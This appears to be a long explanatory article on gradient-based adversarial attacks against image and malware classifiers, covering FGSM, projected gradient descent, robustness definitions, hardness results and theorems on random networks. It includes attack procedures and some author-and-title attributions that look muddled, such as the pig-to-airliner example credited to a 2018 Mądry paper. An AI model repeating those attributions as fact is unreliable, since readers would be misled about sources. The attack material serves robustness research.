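# Gradient-based search for adversarial examples: why it succeeds and what it shows about neural networks

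## What an adversarial example is and how the search is set up

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its correct label stays the same. The best-known cases are images. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a pig that a neural network labels an airliner once someone has added noise too faint to see. Spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness.

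Adversarial examples are surprisingly easy to find. Programs that do little more than run the usual training procedure, but change the input instead of the network's weights, tend to find one within seconds. This is surprising because even a small picture can be altered slightly in an enormous number of ways, and no known efficient method can find the best alteration in general.

### Scores, loss and the input gradient

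A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of k labels. For an image, x is a list of pixel values, scaled here between 0 and 1. A neural network computes a score for each class, s_1(x) to s_k(x), by passing x through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function to the sum. The most common function, the ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The class with the highest score is the predicted label, f(x).

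Write y for the correct label. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class:

M(x) = s_y(x) − max{ s_j(x) : j ≠ y }

The margin is positive when the network classifies x correctly and negative when it makes a mistake. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie, and the goal of an attack is to push x across it.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss L(x, y) on labelled examples. The loss is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability and large when it does not. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through the layers to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and these derivatives give the direction in which to adjust the weights.

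An attack, as Mądry and colleagues describe it, keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. The attack applies the chain rule one step further than training does, back to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, which measures how fast the loss (or some other output score) changes as each pixel gets brighter. Computing it takes about as much computation as one training step on one image.

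For a very small network the whole thing fits on a line. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, take a network with one hidden layer and a single output g(x) between 0 and 1. Its units use the sigmoid, a function that squashes any sum into that range. The derivative with respect to pixel i is

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ hₖ(1 − hₖ) vₖᵢ

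where vₖᵢ is the weight from pixel i to hidden unit k, hₖ is that unit's output, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the final output. Every path from the pixel to the output contributes the product of its weights, scaled by how responsive the units along it are at that point. The factor g(1 − g) shrinks almost to nothing when g is close to 0 or 1, so a very confident network can leave an attack with hardly any slope to follow.

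### Norms, budgets and the white-box setting

Most work uses one of two norms to measure the size of the perturbation δ, the difference between the altered input and the original. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary distance. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The limit on the chosen norm is called the perturbation budget, written ε. An l2 limit allows larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many, while an l∞ limit allows changes to every pixel as long as none exceeds ε.

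For example, each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) uses a common budget of ε = 8/255 in the l∞ norm, which lets the attack change each number by at most eight levels, about 3% of the full range. Changing every number by eight levels produces a perturbation with an l2 length of about 1.74. Even if each number could only go up or down by exactly eight, there would be 2^3072 candidates, a figure with 925 digits.

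*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes that attacks bounded by these norms match real threats poorly. It defends them as a well-defined test, because a network that fails it will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. The natural measure differs in other domains. For malicious PDF files, Biggio and colleagues counted the keywords an attacker adds, and they allowed only additions because removing content can break the document.

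A white-box attack can use the network's weights and so compute its gradients. This setup deliberately favors the attacker. Carlini and colleagues justify it with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. A network that withstands fully informed attackers also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse does not hold. Secrecy may offer little protection anyway. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute classifier on only 100 files, and their attacks on it evaded the real classifier almost as often as attacks made with full knowledge.

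### Three definitions that usually agree

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) noticed in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that researchers were using three different tests for a successful attack. Let x′ be the altered version of an input x, and let c(x) be the true label of x.

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier's answer differs from its earlier answer.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the new input.
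- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the true label of the original input.

A perfect classifier, which gives the true label everywhere, has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition. But if the budget is large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into a genuine 7, the classifier correctly changes its answer from 3 to 7, and the other two definitions count this as a successful attack. This case is realistic. When Biggio and colleagues added a term to their search that pulled it towards real 7s, the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

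The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Diochnos and colleagues study a toy problem where each input is a string of random bits and the true label is 1 when every bit on some list is 1. The classifier uses the same kind of rule, but its list may be wrong. Suppose the true list holds one bit, and the classifier's list holds that bit and 19 others. Their formula for prediction change gives an average of ten flipped bits before the classifier changes its answer. The classifier seems robust by this measure, but it is already wrong on almost half of all inputs, and flipping a single bit makes it wrong on nearly all the others.

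All three definitions coincide if the classifier was right about the original input and the perturbation does not change the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out that accurate classifiers and small perturbations nearly meet both conditions. The distinction rarely matters for a photograph and a perturbation budget of 8/255, but it matters a good deal for theorems about perfect classifiers or growing budgets.

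### Two ways to pose the search

With a budget fixed in advance, the attack raises the loss as far as it can:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

With no budget, it looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

In both cases, x + δ must remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Both compare the output with y, the original image's label, so strictly speaking they look for corrupted instances. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label instead of any wrong label.

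In the budget form, loss is only a proxy for error. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 30% and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. It classifies that input correctly, yet its loss is higher than on an input it misclassifies by giving the correct class 45% and a single rival 55%. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, avoid this problem by having the attack reduce the margin directly. They also prefer the budget form for judging security, since a real attacker has no reason to stop just past the boundary, where a small adjustment to the classifier would undo the attack. The smallest perturbation is the better measure of how sensitive a classifier is.

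An attack that solved either problem exactly would leave little room for dispute, but exact solutions are hard to compute for ReLU networks. Each unit is either on or off. Once we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can solve the problem quickly under the l∞ norm. But the number of on/off patterns can double with every unit added.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network can produce a specified output from a specified set of inputs. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows a method for solving them that avoids exponential time in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the proof, and showed that the problem is this hard even with a single hidden layer. A construction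 by Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, helps show why. It turns a logical formula with m clauses into a ReLU network that, given zeros and ones, outputs the number of clauses those values satisfy. Fractional inputs never produce a higher output than the zeros and ones they round to. The output can therefore reach m only if some set of zeros and ones satisfies every clause, so a method that could always decide whether it reaches m would also solve the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

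Both forms of the search inherit the difficulty. Maximising the loss within a box around the input is NP-hard, according to a proof in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017). For the smallest perturbation even a rough guaranteed answer can be out of reach: *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) contains a proof that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always bound it to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. (That proof uses the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes.)

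These are worst-case results about networks that somebody could build, and the networks that training produces may well be easier. Wurm cites work by Soltanalian showing that the problem stays hard when small random noise is added to every weight, so the hard cases don't depend on exact weight values. That still doesn't show whether the problem is hard for trained networks. In practice, exact solvers work only on small networks, and attacks on larger ones are heuristics that follow the gradient and keep whatever they find.

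### The discovery in 2013

Two groups developed gradient-based attacks on neural networks at about the same time, from different starting points. Biggio and Roli trace the background to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of an email could get it past a linear spam filter. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon after. By 2013 some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. Biggio and colleagues tested this with the budget form of the search. Their algorithm steps down the gradient of the "malicious" score and, whenever a step goes too far from the original file, moves back to the edge of the permitted region. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear malware detector. Nonlinear detectors required more changes, but the attack could evade them too.

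According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to see what image networks had learned and weren't thinking about security when they wrote *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They expected that the smallest change turning one object into another would visibly alter its shape or background. To test this, they looked for the smallest perturbation, measured in the l2 norm, that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. They called this problem hard to solve exactly, so they approximated it by using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label. The resulting changes were almost invisible. They named the altered images "adversarial examples" and found one close to every image they tried, on networks ranging from small digit classifiers to AlexNet, then a leading image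 classifier. They got AlexNet to label a range of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

Szegedy and colleagues also compared adversarial perturbations with random noise, which is probably their most telling result. On one small network for classifying digits, adversarial perturbations with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel caused errors on 100% of the images. Random noise of size 0.3, about five times stronger, caused errors on 5%. They guessed that adversarial examples form a set that has extremely low probability but is dense, somewhat as the rational numbers are among the reals, so that one lies near almost every image. They said they did not understand this well.

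### What a failed search is worth

Finding an adversarial example proves that the network is not robust at that input, because anyone can run the network on the example, see the mistake and measure the distance from the original. A failed search doesn't prove that the network is robust, since it rules out only the candidates it tried. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes the same point about reworded text, where any untried rewording might still fool the classifier.

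This one-sidedness also applies to the standard score, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples for 400 of those. The network's robust accuracy is then at most 50%. A stronger attack may find more adversarial examples and so tighten this upper bound, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes. The smallest-perturbation search also gives an upper bound, because the distance an attack reports is never smaller than the true minimum.

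Trying more inputs at random helps little. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. They call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence works only if no attack gets past it.

In the 2013 experiments, a failed search made vulnerable neural networks look robust. When Biggio and colleagues ran plain gradient descent against the networks, they seemed much more robust than the other classifiers. The slope is flat where a network's output is confident, so for most malicious files the search stopped after a few steps. Once the researchers added the term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, it evaded the networks far more often.

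Šrndić and Laskov got a similar result with another PDF malware detector in the same year. The most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of succeeded on 0.025% of malicious files, and they suggested that the classifier's nonlinearity was protecting it. Biggio and Roli argue that the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack against nonlinear detectors of this kind and evaded them.

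## Why one gradient step is often enough

The simplest gradient attack computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs far less computation than the attacks of the year before, which solved an optimisation problem for each image. On small-image datasets, it made undefended networks misclassify almost nine in ten test images.

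### The best step if the loss were linear

Write g for the input gradient of the loss at x, so that gᵢ is the derivative with respect to pixel i. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times its derivative:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

Suppose for the moment that this is exact. Under an l∞ limit each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the other pixels do, so the attack can treat the pixels one at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is never larger than ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ is ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. The best perturbation is therefore

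δ = ε · sign(g)

and it raises the loss by ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|, which is ε times the l1 norm of the gradient.

An l2 limit applies to all the pixels jointly rather than to each one separately, so the best step changes the more sensitive pixels more. This step points along the gradient, for a gain of ε‖g‖₂. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that the gain is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the l1 norm for an l∞ limit and the l2 norm for an l2 limit.

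For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the whole box (if we ignore the limits on valid pixel values), because the loss depends only on a weighted sum of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% after an FGSM step of 0.25.

### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to the margin, which the attack is designed to lower. Take a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 pixel values and a margin of 2, and suppose that the derivative of the margin with respect to each value is either 0.05 or −0.05. Moving any one value across its entire range, from 0 to 1, changes the margin by only 0.05.

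With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, each value can shift the margin by 0.05 × 0.031 ≈ 0.0016. If all 3,072 shifts lower the margin, they add up to about 4.8, and the margin falls from 2 to −2.8. Changing each value by a little over 3/255 would have been enough to reach the decision boundary.

If each value instead changes by the same amount but with a random sign, most of the shifts cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √3072 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.09. The boundary is then about 23 standard deviations away. To move the margin by 2 in a typical trial, the random changes would have to be about 72% of each value's full range, which would ruin the picture.

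The aligned step has √3072, or about 55, times the effect of a typical random one. In general this factor is ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂. It equals the square root of the dimension when all the derivatives have the same size, about 0.8 times that when they follow a bell curve, and 1 when only one pixel matters. This largely explains why random noise did so little damage in the 2013 experiments compared with much smaller adversarial perturbations. It also explains why training with random noise barely helped in a control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, since the noise almost never resembled an adversarial perturbation. They trained a network on digits with every pixel shifted randomly up or down by ε, and FGSM still fooled it on 86.2% of the test images, against 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

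This arithmetic assumes that the derivatives stay the same over the whole step, and there is no obvious reason why they should in a deep network.

### The linearity argument

In 2014 the usual guess was that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A classifier should ignore changes smaller than the precision of its input. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a difference smaller than that in every pixel carries no information. This is their reason for using the l∞ norm.
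2. A linear score cannot ignore such changes when there are many inputs. If the score is w·x, with n weights of average size m, the perturbation ε·sign(w) changes it by εmn. The l∞ size of the perturbation doesn't depend on n, but its effect grows in proportion to n.
3. Neural networks behave almost linearly, because people design them to be easy to train. ReLU units are linear in pieces, as are maxout units, which return the largest of several linear functions. Engineers also tune sigmoid networks to stay in the middle of the curve, where it is nearly straight.
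4. A perturbation computed as if the network were linear should therefore fool the real network.

On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 handwritten digits, a single FGSM step with ε = 0.25 gave a linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a maxout network 89.4%. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% with ε = 0.1, but the pixel values were rescaled, so this ε isn't comparable with a budget of 8/255. A step of 0.25 on MNIST is easy to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend it because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

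"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests linearity more directly, by plotting a network's ten class scores as one image of a 4 is moved along the FGSM direction. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and once the label became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of step sizes ε. Although the plot covers only one image, it is evidence against the earlier guess that adversarial examples are scattered through the input space like rational numbers among the reals.

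Further evidence comes from testing other models on adversarial examples built for a maxout network. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both got an example wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the maxout network and an RBF network, whose units respond only near particular points, both got an example wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time. This fits the idea that the maxout network had learned something close to the linear classifier, but Goodfellow and colleagues admit that the idea doesn't account for all the shared mistakes.

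A single step still often fails. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports error rates of around 63–69% for FGSM on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the perturbation budget ε ranging from 2 to 32. In a truly linear network, a budget sixteen times larger would push far more images across the boundary. The nearly flat error rate suggests that the linear approximation is good close to the image and poor further out. Stronger attacks do much better. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, reduces a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.78% on ordinary images to 0% at a budget of 8/255.

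### Does linearity explain adversarial examples?

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) rejects the linear explanation. Its main objection is that the score w·x also grows with the number of pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the number of pixels increases, the score and the perturbation's effect on it grow at the same rate, so the attacker gains nothing from a larger image.

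They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which multiplies the dimension by about 51. They trained a linear classifier on each version, and both had an error rate of 2.7%. They needed perturbations with an l2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones to get 99% of the digits misclassified. In both cases the average change was about 0.16 per pixel, and the perturbations looked equally strong.

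Tanay and Griffin also constructed a 10,000-dimensional problem where a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, so linear behaviour in many dimensions was not enough to produce them there. Each picture has random noise in its left half, and its right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A trained linear classifier gives the left half weights near zero and the right half roughly equal weights. Pushing a black-sided picture to the decision boundary turns its right half mid-grey, and pushing it further turns that half white, so the picture then belongs to the other class.

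Tanay and Griffin argue that even when linear classifiers can be fooled, the phenomenon is different from the one seen in deep networks. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are plainly visible and look like an average 3 minus an average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet, a deep ImageNet classifier, are invisible and look like fine-grained noise.

I think the disagreement about dimension comes down to how well the weights line up with the image.

 

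The score w·x is a sum of n products. If the weights follow the features that separate the classes, as they do for the black and white halves, most of the products have the same sign and the sum grows in proportion to n. If the weights have little to do with the image, the products largely cancel, as they do for random noise, and the sum grows only like √n. In that case, the effect of an aligned perturbation relative to the score grows like √n as images get larger.

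Networks start out in that unaligned state. Engineers set the initial weights to a typical size of about 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, so that signals keep the same scale from layer to layer. An aligned step therefore changes the output by about εd/√d, or ε√d, which corrects the original claim that the change grows in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √d rate for a wide range of ReLU architectures before training.

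To check whether training removes this growth, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the l1 norm of the gradient kept growing like √d and the networks became easier to fool. Enlarging the images had made no difference to Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers. Strong enough training against attacks removed the effect, so high dimension does not make it inevitable.

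Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested whether the first-order term dominates. They trained networks by several methods, some penalising large gradients and others using attacks of one or seven steps. A network's vulnerability depended almost entirely on its average gradient norm, regardless of the training method. The perturbation budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of 8/255, so the evidence is strongest for very small perturbations.

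Near-linearity explains why a single step finds an adversarial example when the margin is small compared with ε‖g‖₁, but not why training leaves networks with such large gradients and small margins. This is narrower than the original argument. Tanay and Griffin propose, as an explanation for the gradients and margins, that the decision boundary tilts until it lies close to the data. Salvatore and colleagues still list local linearity as one of several competing explanations for adversarial examples.

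### A theorem for random networks

Networks with random weights are provably nearly linear. The linear case shows why a small step can be enough. Let x have length √d, which is typical when each coordinate has a size of about 1, and let w be a random vector of length 1. Then w·x is usually of order 1, because only a small part of x points in any one random direction. Moving x along w by slightly more than |w·x|, in the direction that brings w·x towards zero, flips the sign of w·x. This step has a length of about 1, while x has length √d, so the relative change is tiny when d is large.

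Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove that the same thing happens in a nonlinear network with k hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σₗ aₗ ψ(wₗ·x)

Here ψ is the activation function, each aₗ is 1 or −1 at random, and each wₗ is a random Gaussian vector with a length of about 1. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. For a smooth ψ and an input of length √d, three facts hold with high probability:

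- The output f(x) is at most of order 1. It is a sum of k terms with random signs, which grows like √k, divided by √k.
- The gradient ∇f(x) has a length of order 1, for much the same reason.
- The curvature is at most of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Curvature here means the largest rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves. In a fixed direction the second derivative is only about 1/d, but the worst of all the directions in d-dimensional space brings it up to about 1/√d.

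The key lemma connects these facts. Choose a number η, the amount by which the output should change, and take a step of η∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖². If f were linear, the output would change by exactly η. For the real f,

f(x + η∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²) = f(x) + η + error

where the size of the error is at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient, ‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖/‖∇f(x)‖, over all δ no longer than the step. The proof follows the output along the straight line from x to the new point. At each moment its rate of change is η plus a correction, and the correction is no larger than |η| times the relative change in the gradient so far. Adding up the corrections along the line gives the bound.

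To flip the sign, we choose η with the opposite sign to f(x) and ten times its likely size. Since η is still a constant and the gradient has length of order 1, the step also has constant length. Over that distance, a curvature of about 1/√d changes the gradient by only about 1/√d, which becomes negligible as d grows. Once the gradient's relative change is below 10%, the error in the linear approximation is at most 0.1|η|. The original output offsets at most another 0.1|η|, so the new output is at least 0.8|η| past zero.

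With d = 10,000, for instance, the input has length 100, and a step of length 5 would change a gradient of length 1 by about 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms. The function can still be very complicated over distances comparable to 100, but the attack's step is much shorter than that.

ReLU networks need a different proof, because their gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues show that a short step switches only a small share of the units, so the network's gradient changes little. Their result for smooth activations holds as long as the number of hidden units grows more slowly than exponentially in the number of inputs, d. The ReLU result also requires somewhat more hidden units than inputs. In simulations with one hidden layer and more than about 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a gradient step flipped the sign of the output for all 10,000 samples, and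 the required step size η stayed about the same as the networks grew.

The theorem is about a step along the gradient, measured in the l2 norm, whereas FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's components. The same linear approximation justifies both.

### Earlier and later theorems

Bubeck and colleagues built on *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), in which Daniely and Schacham studied random ReLU networks where each layer is much narrower than the one before. Daniely and Schacham proved that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with ever smaller steps, flips the output of these networks within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

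Their proof doesn't need the network to be nearly linear, only that the gradient's length stays above a fixed bound throughout a small ball around x, which they show holds even though some units switch on or off within the ball. An attack that keeps following the gradient therefore lowers the output at a guaranteed rate, and because the output starts close to zero, it soon crosses zero. The gradient may change direction along the way, which would make a single long step fail, but an attack that takes many small steps can follow the new direction.

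Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the narrowing layers were unnecessary and that convolutional networks would behave the same way. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the narrowing condition for any fixed number of layers, provided no layer is extremely wide compared with the narrowest. They also found that if the depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function, so no nearby input changes the sign of the output.

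In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) remove the upper limit on width and allow a much broader class of activation functions. They prove near-linearity only along the gradient direction, which is all that a one-step attack uses. This direction depends on the same random weights as the function, which complicates the proof. They therefore fix the few combinations of weights that determine the gradient and treat the rest as fresh randomness.

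Convolutional networks took longer to analyze because they reuse the same weights across the image and so contain less independent randomness. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for them but gives no method for finding one. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) then proved that a single gradient step of constant length flips the output with at least 95% probability. For typical inputs, this length is of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the shortest possible. Their theorem covers networks with smooth activations, a fixed number of layers, and limits on the layers' widths. They conjecture that it also holds for ReLU.

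### Trained networks

These theorems show that a small step changes a random network's prediction. The change isn't an error, because the network hasn't learned anything and its output has no correct label. The theorems describe a network at the start of training, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

There is some evidence that the short distances persist after training. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate even digits from odd ones, after scaling every MNIST image to a length of 28. For most of the 1,000 images they tried, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. Their theory for random networks predicts a distance of about 1, up to logarithmic factors.

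*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves a result about training two-layer ReLU networks on small training sets whose inputs have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. A network can fit such data robustly if each training example has its own hidden unit that responds only to that example. Changing this network's output takes a perturbation of length on the order of √d.

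Training doesn't find this solution. If gradient flow classifies all the examples correctly and drives the loss to zero, it converges towards a network that a much smaller perturbation can fool. When the number of examples is proportional to d and they are close enough to perpendicular, a perturbation of constant length is enough. The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for one of the classes, works on every training example. It is a multiple of the difference between the sum of one class's training inputs and the sum of the other's, so an attacker could compute it without seeing the network. The proof requires fewer examples than input dimensions, but in experiments the perturbation also worked on almost all the examples in much larger datasets.

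Whether a trained network is robust depends on its architecture as well as its data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) shows that small perturbations also fool a two-layer ReLU network trained on well-separated clusters, even though the network classifies new examples well. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version of it and proved that training on clustered data then gives a network that is both accurate and robust. The datasets in these results don't look much like collections of photographs.

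The theorems also don't cover networks trained to resist FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by including such examples in its training. Bubeck and colleagues write that later researchers could still fool networks trained this way with attacks that take several gradient steps, and that explaining this theoretically remains a challenge.

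## Repeated gradient steps within a fixed budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no robustness against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps. Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss. The 2013 search by Biggio and colleagues worked in much the same way. PGD has since become the most popular white-box attack.

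### The algorithm

For an l∞ budget, PGD works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the box of inputs within ε of the original x.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step size α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Project back into the permitted region. Any value that is now more than ε from its original goes back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back to 0 or 1.
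5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, keeping the best point so far.
6. Start again from a new random point. The attack succeeds if any run finds a misclassified input.

In symbols, one update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)) )

where Π is the projection. With an l2 budget, the step instead has length α and points along the gradient, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε back to length ε. FGSM is the special case with no random start and a single step of size ε. A PGD attack with 100 steps and five random starts costs about 500 times as much.

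### A two-dimensional example

Take an input with only two values, and let a and b be the changes to them, measured as fractions of ε. Both must stay between −1 and 1. Suppose the margin near this input is

M = 1 − 0.8a + 0.2b − ab

The goal is to push the margin M below zero. At the original input, the derivative of M is −0.8 for a and 0.2 for b, so FGSM raises a and lowers b as far as the budget allows, to (1, −1). M is 1 there, the same as at the start. The step fails because the derivative for b is 0.2 − a, which becomes negative once a passes 0.2, so lowering b then raises M.

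PGD with a step size of 0.5, started at the original input for simplicity, corrects this mistake:

- The first step goes to (0.5, −0.5), where M is 0.75. Both derivatives are now −0.3, so the attack should raise both values.
- The second step goes to (1, 0), where M is 0.2.
- The third step would go to (1.5, 0.5). The projection moves it back to (1, 0.5), where M is −0.2 and the network makes a mistake.

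One more step reaches (1, 1), where M is −0.6, the lowest value in the square.

The attack can fail from a different start. From (−0.5, −0.9), the first step leads to the corner (−1, −1), where M is 0.6 and any small permitted move raises it. The attack is stuck at this local optimum, and the input is still correctly classified. With very small steps, about a quarter of random starts end in this corner, so five independent starts would all fail less than once in a thousand attempts.

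### Step size, number of steps and restarts

A poorly chosen step size can also make a run fail. In the same example, a run that starts at (−0.5, 0) with steps of 0.5 soon begins to alternate forever between (0, −0.5) and (0.5, −1), with M stuck at 0.9. Halving the step size breaks the cycle, and six more steps lead to a misclassified input. If the steps are very small, however, the attack may run out of them before it reaches a misclassified input.

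Mądry and colleagues measured how more steps and restarts affected an MNIST network they had trained to resist PGD. The budget was 0.3, and the network classified 98.8% of unaltered test images correctly.

| Attack | Random starts | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

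"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used a standard attack on MNIST of 40 steps of 0.01. A pixel could therefore move at most 0.4, too little to cross the permitted range of 0.6 from one edge to the other. On a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after seven gradient steps and 45.8% after 20.

In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) advise anyone tuning PGD to choose the step size and loss with a single start, then use any remaining computing time for restarts. They found the common recipe, which uses sign steps of about ε/10 and the cross-entropy loss, suboptimal on every dataset and network they had tested over the previous year. They prefer to begin with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each coordinate, and to cut the step size tenfold halfway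 through the run and again at three-quarters.

### The choice of loss

The flat slopes that stopped the 2013 searches can also appear when an attack uses cross-entropy. Let p_j be the probability that the network gives class j. The input gradient of the cross-entropy is

∇L = Σ p_j (∇s_j − ∇s_y), summed over the wrong classes j

Each term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss points in the direction that raises a wrong class's score relative to the correct one, and is weighted by that wrong class's probability. If only one wrong class has a non-negligible probability, its weight is about 1/(1 + e^M), where the margin M is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. This weight shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident in the correct class.

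| Margin | Weight on the gradient | Result in single-precision arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | accurate |
| 10 | 0.000045 | accurate |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | the correct class's part of the gradient becomes zero |
| 110 | about 10⁻⁴⁸ | the whole gradient becomes zero |

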